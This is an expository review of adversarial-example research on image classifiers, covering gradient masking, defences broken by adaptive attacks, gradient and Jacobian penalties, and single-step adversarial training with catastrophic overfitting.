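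Nayebi and Ganguli attacked networks on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Under attack, a saturated sigmoid network scored 94.43% accuracy and a saturated convolutional network scored 98.45%. The ordinary versions scored 0% and 5.62%, and versions trained on FGSM examples scored 81.71% and 83.83%. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to iterative attacks and made a claim about finite distances, concluding that an attacker could move a long way in pixel space without changing the output probabilities much.

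In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

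Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient. This barely changes the units' outputs, but it makes the derivatives large enough for the computer to represent. When they applied the resulting single-step perturbation to the unmodified saturated network, its accuracy under FGSM fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar fix for a ReLU network lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and did not claim to have broken the original networks, only that nobody had yet ruled out the numerical explanation.

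### Nine defences at one conference

Distillation and saturation are cases where a local measure of robustness failed. Their designers set out to make derivatives small, succeeded, and treated this as a sign of robustness. Even if computed exactly, those derivatives would have been a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary. Explicit gradient penalties also aim to make derivatives small, but by a different method.

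Other defences obstruct the attacker's search by making the gradient unavailable or wrong, without making the model less sensitive to small input changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. It found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

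| Defence | Method | Test | Accuracy under their attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of bits | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual inputs | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
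| Random resizing and padding | Alters the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST, ℓ2 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

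The last two are the defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

Thermometer encoding shows how such a defence works and how an attacker gets round it. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same while the value moves within a level and jumps when it crosses into the next one, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The attack reduced accuracy from the 50% the designers had found to 0%. A version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

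To attack random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, since a single draw's gradient can point the wrong way. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with single-step attacks. PixelDefend runs a network many times in succession, which makes gradients vanish or explode, so they replaced the whole process with a simple approximation when computing gradients.

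Most of these defences only obstruct the search for adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding would also mislead a local measure of robustness, as would reducing the number of colour levels, one of the input transformations. Both make the output a step function of the input, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality failed in a simpler way, missing high-confidence adversarial examples that the researchers had made on the undefended classifier without taking the detector into account.

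Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They found adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual version only approximates those images, which disrupted the attack and limited its success rate to 45%. This does not show that the other 55% of images were safe.

They also list signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, random sampling may find errors that gradient attacks miss, or accuracy may stay above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested thirteen more defences and found this last sign in one that reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of 0.5. At that size, an attacker can turn every image the same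 uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. According to the literature review in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the thirteen defences were also broken, like the earlier ones.

### Later cases

Defences that obstruct an attack's search for adversarial examples have remained a problem even though AutoAttack has become a standard test. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It makes a prediction from each of several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which discounts the most confident predictions. Attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation produce images that look like the target class, which people had often taken as a sign of robustness.

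Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, mostly because of the defence's randomness. Distillation flattens the local slopes, but here they were steep and pointed in unhelpful directions. They attacked a copy of the model with a plain average in place of CrossMax, averaged gradients over many random draws, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. At ε = 8/255, AutoAttack had left a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Their best combination of attacks lowered these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. They used only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far larger than the sampling uncertainty.

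Attacks can also be faulty. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, and the designer of the defence found it. For the corrected version, the researchers saved the altered images and checked the size of the perturbations with a separate program.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes two further cases. In the first, earlier tests overestimated the robustness of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, because some training settings cause gradient masking. In the second, evaluations computed incorrect gradients through defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. The tool DiffBreak now computes these gradients correctly, but the correct computation can need a lot of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial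 Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces this by storing the intermediate images and noise and recomputing one step at a time.

Some researchers now deliberately obstruct the attacker's search for adversarial examples. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence against attackers who can see a model's scores but not its weights. It distorts the scores so that the attacker's estimate of the gradient points in the wrong direction. The defence kept its performance under two attacks adapted to it, one of which averages repeated answers, which removes random noise but not a consistent error in direction. The defence may be useful when the weights are secret, but it is not evidence that the nearest adversarial example is any further away.

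## Penalising the input gradient

A gradient penalty adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so that training reduces both. It is the most direct test of whether robustness to infinitesimal perturbations extends to finite ones, because it constrains only the slope at the training images. Against attacks of size 1/255 to 2/255, networks trained with a well-tuned penalty are about as robust as adversarially trained ones. At 4/255 to 8/255, they are less robust, by 2 to 18 percentage points in the comparisons below.

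### The penalty and double backpropagation

The simplest penalized loss is

L(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the star again denotes the dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Some versions square it.

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced a penalty of this kind in 1991 and called it double backpropagation. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recount, they argued that a classifier slightly less sensitive to its input should do better on new data; they were not trying to defend against attackers. The method is named for its two backward passes. The first computes the input gradient, and the second goes back through that computation to find how to change the weights to reduce the gradient. On a large vision network, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that training with such a penalty took about 2.5 times as much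 compute as ordinary training, compared with 3.9 times for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed the squared ℓ2 version as a defence against adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Ross and Doshi-Velez did not connect it to adversarial training, although the two methods are closely related.

### Why training on small attacks is a gradient penalty

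Suppose a trainer gives equal weight to each clean image and an attacked copy x + δ, where δ is the change of size ε that maximizes the first-order term. For ℓ∞ this is the FGSM perturbation. By the definition of the dual norm, ⟨∇ₓL, δ⟩ = ε‖∇ₓL‖*, so

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖* + R(δ)

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL(x)‖* + ½R(δ)

The linearization error R(δ) shrinks faster than ε, so for small enough ε this is a gradient penalty with λ = ε/2. Training on attacked images alone gives λ = ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give this proof and add that training on ℓ2 attacks corresponds in the same way to double backpropagation.

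The proof also shows that a gradient penalty does not directly penalise R(δ), whereas adversarial training does, because the loss at x + δ includes R(δ).

Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty differently, in a way that takes curvature into account. Their attacker may make a change of any size r but pays a cost of r²/(2τ) for it. If no second derivative exceeds C, and G is the dual norm of the gradient, the attacker gains at most

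rG + ½Cr² − r²/(2τ)

For τ < 1/C, this expression has a maximum of (λ/2)G² at r = λG, where λ = τ/(1 − τC). The penalized loss L + (λ/2)G² is therefore an upper bound on what this attacker can achieve.

In practice the trainer chooses λ without knowing C. Solving for τ gives τ = λ/(1 + λC), so a given λ protects against a weaker attacker when the curvature is larger. At λ = 1, τ is 0.5 if C = 1 but only about 0.01 if C = 100. The attacker's best change in this bound also has size λG, which shrinks with the gradient, whereas a real attacker with a limit of 8/255 can use the full 8/255 every time.

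### Equal trade-offs at small attack sizes

The best evidence that controlling the slope is enough comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. They trained many copies of a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10, varying the method and strength of regularization. The methods were ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, training on single-step attacks, and training on 7-step PGD attacks. They then attacked every network with PGD and measured its vulnerability, meaning how often the attack changed the predicted class.

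These methods all gave nearly the same curve of accuracy against vulnerability. Two networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. This is a strong result, because PGD training uses information about the loss away from the image and here gained nothing from it. The choice of norm also hardly mattered, because penalising either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm reduced the other in proportion.

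Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also explain why gradients are large. Standard initialization gives the weights of a unit with d inputs a typical size of 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts each input by ε, matching the sign of its weight, therefore changes the unit's output by about ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d. They prove that the same growth holds at initialization for a wide class of deep ReLU networks. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The gradients still grew with √d unless the regularization was strong. An ImageNet network with 224 by 224 pixel images has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 network, so by this rule its first-order vulnerability would be about seven times greater at initialization.

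But the comparison of training methods used the small attacks mentioned earlier, which were 0.5% of the pixel range, whereas 8/255 is 3.1%. The experiments on image size used even smaller attacks, at 0.08%. The equivalence proof implies that the methods should agree at such sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would still agree at 8/255.

During training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The gap was larger for larger images, and PGD training did not remove it. So penalizing the gradient at the training images may not give even infinitesimal robustness at new images, and some of a penalized network's vulnerability may be unrelated to the linearization error.

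### Finite differences, and a gap that widens with ε

Finlay and Oberman tested gradient penalties at larger sizes. Double backpropagation was too slow for their ImageNet networks, so they estimated the slope from two values of the loss. They find the direction d of steepest increase, scale it to length 1, take a step of length h and use

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

They treat d as fixed when updating the weights, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For ℓ∞ attacks they use d = sign(∇ₓL)/√N, where N is the number of inputs, so x + hd is an FGSM example with a small step.

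The estimate includes the linearization error over the step as well as the slope. Finlay and Oberman argue that training therefore also reduces ω, their bound on that error, which penalising the exact gradient would not do. This holds only over the length of the step, h, which they set to 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this moves each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01/√3072 ≈ 0.00018, or about 0.05/255. An attack of 8/255 goes about 170 times further. A kink right next to the image could affect the estimate, but one at 3/255 would not.

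The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their four attacks combined, for 1,000 images per network and with the squared ℓ1 penalty.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
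| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalty produces finite-size robustness, raising accuracy at 8/255 from 1.1% to 41.3%, and takes less than half the time of PGD training. But its disadvantage grows with the size of the attack. At 2/255, the network with the stronger penalty is 1.7 points less accurate than the network trained on attacks of that size. At 8/255, the corresponding gap is 12.7 points. Finlay and Oberman put the gap at about 5%, which fits the comparison with the network trained at 2/255 but understates the one with the network trained at 8/255. Some of the 12.7 points may reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, because the penalized network is 7.3 points better on clean images.

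On ImageNet, the benefit almost disappears at the larger perturbation size. Finlay and Oberman's stronger penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, but only from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255. They used an ℓ2 penalty and tested it with ℓ∞ attacks, which may have hurt the results, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the norm made little difference on CIFAR-10. Finlay and Oberman did not compare with an adversarially trained network because training one would have taken too long.

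The penalty looks better in the ℓ2 norm. The most strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network had an average adversarial distance of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for PGD training at 8/255 and 0.12 for ordinary training. But the PGD network was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network misclassified 20.3% of clean images.

### Jacobian penalties

A network can reduce the gradient of its loss by becoming more confident, as in defensive distillation. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

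∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value. The vector p holds the class probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. As p approaches e, the gradient vanishes however large J is, so the penalty does little to shrink J. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) raise this problem in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* and penalize the derivatives of the network's outputs instead.

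The obstacle is cost. Computing the Jacobian exactly takes a backward pass for every class, which means 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this with a random projection. For K classes, scores z and a random vector v of length 1,

‖J‖²_F = K · E[ ‖∇ₓ(v · z)‖₂² ]

The left side is the sum of the squared entries of J. The right side needs only one backward pass per random vector, and training with a single vector per image gave networks almost identical to those trained with the exact method. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 115 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. On MNIST, the penalized networks resisted FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack better than networks with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting.

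Seck and colleagues wrote that penalizing derivatives at the training points alone is ineffective against adversarial examples, but their own test supports this only in part. They trained three MNIST networks with penalties of different strengths and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Compared with the weakest penalty, the strongest roughly doubled accuracy under attack, from 23% to 45% for one network, from 14% to 30% for another and from 3% to 6% for the third. Still, none of these networks is robust. An ε of 0.3 is more than 76/255, which is very demanding for a purely local penalty. FGSM is also a weak attack, and a stronger one would probably have lowered the figures.

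Seck and colleagues also trained on FGSM examples, penalizing the derivatives at those examples as well as at the original images. They reasoned that if the outputs are flat at both an image and its adversarial example, they should barely change in between. But the inequality they cite requires small derivatives along the whole segment, and a function can be flat at both ends and steep in the middle, as a sigmoid is. At ε = 0.3, the extra penalty raised FGSM accuracy from 95.7% to 97.6% for one network and from 95.5% to 96.6% for another, but lowered it from 98.7% to 97.8% for the third. They did not test the networks against multi-step attacks.

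Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared Jacobian penalties with PGD training at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation size. His tests did not indicate gradient masking in the penalized networks, which he had called "prime candidates" for an investigation into it because their training directly minimizes gradients. At the strongest penalty, accuracy was 13% under PGD and 22% under a gradient-free attack, so the gradients were useful to the attacker. PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to zero, as it should. The FGSM and PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.67, close to the 0.72 of the PGD-trained network and far above the 0.07 of a network that did mask its gradients.

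The penalized networks were not very robust. In the table, the gradient norm is the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient on test images. The linearization error is the average error in predicting the score of the chosen class from its gradient, as a multiple of the true score.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient norm | Linearization error, 8/255 | Linearization error, 16/255 |
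| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0% | 0.068 | 3.9 | 30 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5% | 4.0% | 0.044 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 10.0% | 0.025 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 66.0% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The last two networks have similar clean accuracy and similar gradients, but the PGD-trained one is almost three times as accurate under AutoAttack. Their linearisation errors are also similar at 8/255, but from there to 16/255 the error grows fivefold in the penalised network and by only a third in the PGD-trained one. This is what one would expect if the penalty had made the network close to linear near the image but not further out.

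I would not rely heavily on these numbers. Gomes's paper is an unfinished draft containing working notes, and its accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, so they appear to come from about 200 images. The relative error can be very large when the true score is close to zero. The gradient norm also does not account for the margin, which may have been smaller in the penalised network.

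### Smooth networks on ImageNet

The strongest results for gradient penalties come from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. The researchers fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's inputs. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the penalty is equivalent, to first order, to training on attacks of size 6/255. The table compares this network's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of a network of the same size trained on 3-step PGD attacks of size 4/255, using the best available recipe.

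| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD training at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255, the penalized network reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained one, with 63% of the compute per training step. The claim of over 90% of state-of-the-art robustness is based on this 92% figure. A larger PGD-trained transformer in the same paper reaches 59.6% robust accuracy, so the comparison is with the state of the art for networks of this size. Increasing the penalty weight to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

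The gap again widens with ε, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. In a further test with 100-step PGD at sizes up to 32/255, the gap kept growing at first but never reached 10 points, and both accuracies eventually fell to zero.

They ran a smaller test at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the penalized network scored 39.6% under AutoAttack and the PGD-trained one 42.1%. On clean images, the penalized network scored 77.7% and the PGD-trained one 69.8%. The gap under attack is smaller than Finlay and Oberman or Gomes found, but the PGD-trained network was a fairly weak baseline. In Gomes's tests, the best published defence had 61.5% accuracy under the same attack and 88% on clean images, though with a different architecture and training set.

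#### Why the activation function matters

Earlier attempts to use gradient penalties on ImageNet gave poor results, which the researchers attribute mainly to ReLU units. They took a ResNet-50, an older type of network, and made copies that used GELU or SiLU units instead, which are smooth functions shaped roughly like a ReLU. They then trained each version with a gradient penalty and with PGD.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
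| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth units improved robust accuracy by more than 23 points with the penalty and by less than 2 points with PGD training. The paper attributes this difference to optimization. Reducing the input gradient requires its derivative with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the derivative does not capture these jumps. Double backpropagation can therefore account for changes in the size of the weights, but not for changes in which units are on. PGD training avoids the problem because it only needs derivatives of the loss itself, which is continuous.

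Smoothness may also help in another way. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit that switches on at 3/255, the kink has no effect on the gradient at the image. In a GELU network the same transition is gradual, so it slightly affects the gradient at the image, and a penalty on that gradient could reduce the effect. The paper does not test this.

Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and Finlay and Oberman got real gains with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, although its images are much smaller than ImageNet's, and Finlay and Oberman's finite step can detect a unit that switches on or off within that step. The ImageNet researchers also tried only one training recipe for the ReLU network, and they found that the method was sensitive to the recipe. Even smooth networks failed to train without an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate.

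#### Whether the robustness is real

One of the paper's measurements is a good example of gradient masking. For an undefended ResNet-50, 10-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images. The average gradient norm on those images was 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack then succeeded on all of those images, so the tiny gradients had only marked where PGD could not get started.

The penalized transformer does not seem to owe its robustness to this effect. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54%, not far above the 51.6% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. Adding more attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points, and doubling the number of steps by 0.02. Adversarial examples made on the PGD-trained network were less effective, leaving 63.6% accuracy. These are good checks, but the team that proposed the method ran all of them.

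At the clean images, the penalised and PGD-trained transformers both have an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31, and their largest second derivatives average 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. The corresponding figures for the undefended network are 28.7 and about a million. Penalising only the gradient therefore almost eliminated the curvature as well, although no theorem guarantees this. The researchers attribute this to the smoothness of modern architectures.

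They then moved each image in steps towards an adversarial example at 4/255. The gradient and the loss grew in both networks, but faster in the penalized one, whose curvature rose sharply just beyond the clean image. So the two networks differ in robustness because of how they behave elsewhere in the ball, which no measurement at the clean image would reveal. The researchers suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to the clean images, meaning that it is unusually flat exactly where the penalty applied.

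If so, penalising the gradient at other points should help. Further training with the penalty at randomly perturbed images raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Applying the penalty at PGD examples gave 56.5%, slightly above ordinary PGD training, but that run started from the PGD-trained network, so most of its robustness came from the earlier training.

The researchers also tried constraining only the gradient's direction and not its size. They trained a network so that the gradient of a class score lined up with the edges in the image, because robust networks tend to have such gradients. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 60% of the PGD-trained network's score. In a variant that matched only the absolute values of the gradient, the network met the target with a gradient that kept changing sign between nearby pixels, and it gained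 no robustness.

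## Training on single-step attacks

A gradient penalty constrains the slope of the loss at the training images, whereas training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at points 8/255 away from them. FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD training. For very small perturbations it is equivalent to a gradient penalty, but at 8/255 it can produce a network that resists FGSM almost perfectly while multi-step attacks of the same size succeed on nearly every image.

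### A finite step in an infinitesimal direction

FGSM training replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with a single guess:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y) ]

A single-step attack takes a step of finite size, but the direction comes from the gradient at x, which describes only infinitesimal changes. The ℓ∞ box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and training computes the loss only at the corner in the direction given by the gradient. This is the corner with the highest loss if the loss is nearly linear throughout the box, but otherwise the perturbation may be harmless.

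The weights θ appear twice in the formula, in the loss and in the gradient that selects the corner. Training can therefore lower the objective either by making the loss low throughout the box or by reshaping the loss so that the gradient selects a corner where it is low, even if it is high elsewhere. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a sufficiently flexible network can reach a global minimum in either way, and they call the minimum with the misleading gradient degenerate.

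An invented example shows how little the training loss may reveal. Let s be the distance moved along the FGSM direction, in 255ths of the pixel range, and suppose the margin is

m(s) = (s − 1)(s − 5) / 5

The margin is 1 at the image and 4.2 at s = 8, so the network is more confident about the FGSM example than about the original, but it misclassifies every point between 1/255 and 5/255. At the image, the margin falls at a rate of 1.2 per 1/255, which would take it to −8.6 at 8/255 if the slope stayed constant. Because of this steep initial slope, a gradient penalty would be large for this network, even though its FGSM training loss is very low. PGD with steps of 2/255 finds an error at its first step.

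### Sharp curvature near the data

Tramèr and colleagues found the degenerate minimum in real networks. They examined an Inception v3 classifier that Alexey Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks of up to 16/256, and trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. The attack was Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

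Step-LL reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% against the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two attacks moved the image in almost unrelated directions. Adversarial training weakened the single-step attack by making the gradient point in the wrong direction. It did not shrink the gradient, which is how defensive distillation hides the boundary; the average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

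Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature in a small region around each image. To get out of this region before computing the gradient, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack called R+FGSM, which starts with a small random move:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

Here N(0, I) is a vector of independent normal random numbers, so the first line moves every input value up or down by α at random. The two moves add up to at most ε, and the attack still computes only one gradient. R+Step-LL adds the same random move to Step-LL. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet test images at ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, with the error rate on the unaltered test set for comparison.

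| Network | Clean images | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two steps of Step-LL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Under Step-LL, the trained Inception v3 makes hardly more errors than on clean images. Adding a random move before the gradient step raises its error rate by 38 percentage points, even though the move uses half of the permitted perturbation. This attack, R+Step-LL, also causes more errors on this network than two gradient steps do, so a random direction is a better start than the gradient at the image. On the larger network the effect is weaker, and two gradient steps work slightly better than R+Step-LL.

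Attacks computed on other networks exposed the same weakness. Step-LL examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave the trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for examples computed on the trained network itself. Examples computed on the trained network were also relatively harmless to undefended networks. This suggests that training had not only taught the network to recognize Step-LL perturbations but had also made its gradients produce weak ones.

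As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the training examples come from attacks on other, fixed networks. Training does not change the gradients of those networks. For Inception ResNet v2, this method lowered the highest error rate under a set of transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. It gave no such protection against R+Step-LL or iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients. In a 2020 note, the researchers add that a later transfer attack cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22%.

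### Catastrophic overfitting and random starts

If attackers can use a random start, so can trainers. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST and got a network with over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter got much better results with a similar method. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give its formula as

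δ = Π(η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)))

where each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε, and Π clips the result to the permitted box. R+FGSM moves every value by the same α and shortens the gradient step to stay within ε. Wong's method varies the size of the random move from value to value, takes the full gradient step and then clips. If the noise and the signs of the gradient are independent, the average move in the attack direction is ¾ε, or 6/255 for an ε of 8/255. Some values move by the full ε and others hardly at all. As Tramèr and colleagues describe the result, well-chosen step sizes and early stopping made this training about as effective as training on multi-step attacks.

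Early stopping matters because training on single-step attacks can lead to what Wong and his co-authors called catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to multi-step attacks may suddenly fall to almost nothing, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. The network has overfitted to the attack, rather than to the training images as in ordinary overfitting, so it still classifies new images well, including new FGSM examples.

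Random starts delay or prevent the collapse at 8/255 but often fail at larger perturbation sizes. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with random-start FGSM at 16/255, and all three runs collapsed. At the end of training, the network they report classified 80.8% of clean images and 76.6% of FGSM examples correctly, but its accuracy was 0% under 10-step PGD and AutoAttack. The best checkpoint saved during training reached 12.6% under AutoAttack. A refinement called N-FGSM uses stronger noise and omits the clipping.

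### The collapse on CIFAR-10

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) documents the collapse in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and no random start. In one epoch (one pass through the training images), accuracy under 10-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the collapse did not show up in the training loss.

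Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about every quarter of an epoch. A batch is the group of images, here 128, used for one update of the weights. Three measurements changed between two consecutive saves, as follows.

| Measurement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

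The drop in the cosine explains why the other two numbers diverged. When the cosine was 0.82, FGSM was still a fair substitute for PGD. Once it fell to 0, FGSM was perturbing the images in directions unrelated to the adversarial ones. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images with slight noise added, so its clean accuracy rose.

Saving the network more often showed that the collapse was less abrupt than it looks between epochs. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. The images also failed in a fairly regular order. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these had started with smaller margins on the clean image (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the rest). Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

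A test that is slightly too weak can miss the collapse. Robust accuracy measured with three attack steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10. Someone monitoring training with the three-step attack would have concluded that robustness was improving.

### Epsilon overfitting

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of a collapsed network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, after FGSM steps of many other sizes. The network was robust to a step of 6/255 but not to one of 2/255. When the step went in the opposite direction, against the sign of the gradient, the network was robust at 2/255 but not at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting because the network does well at certain perturbation sizes and badly at others.

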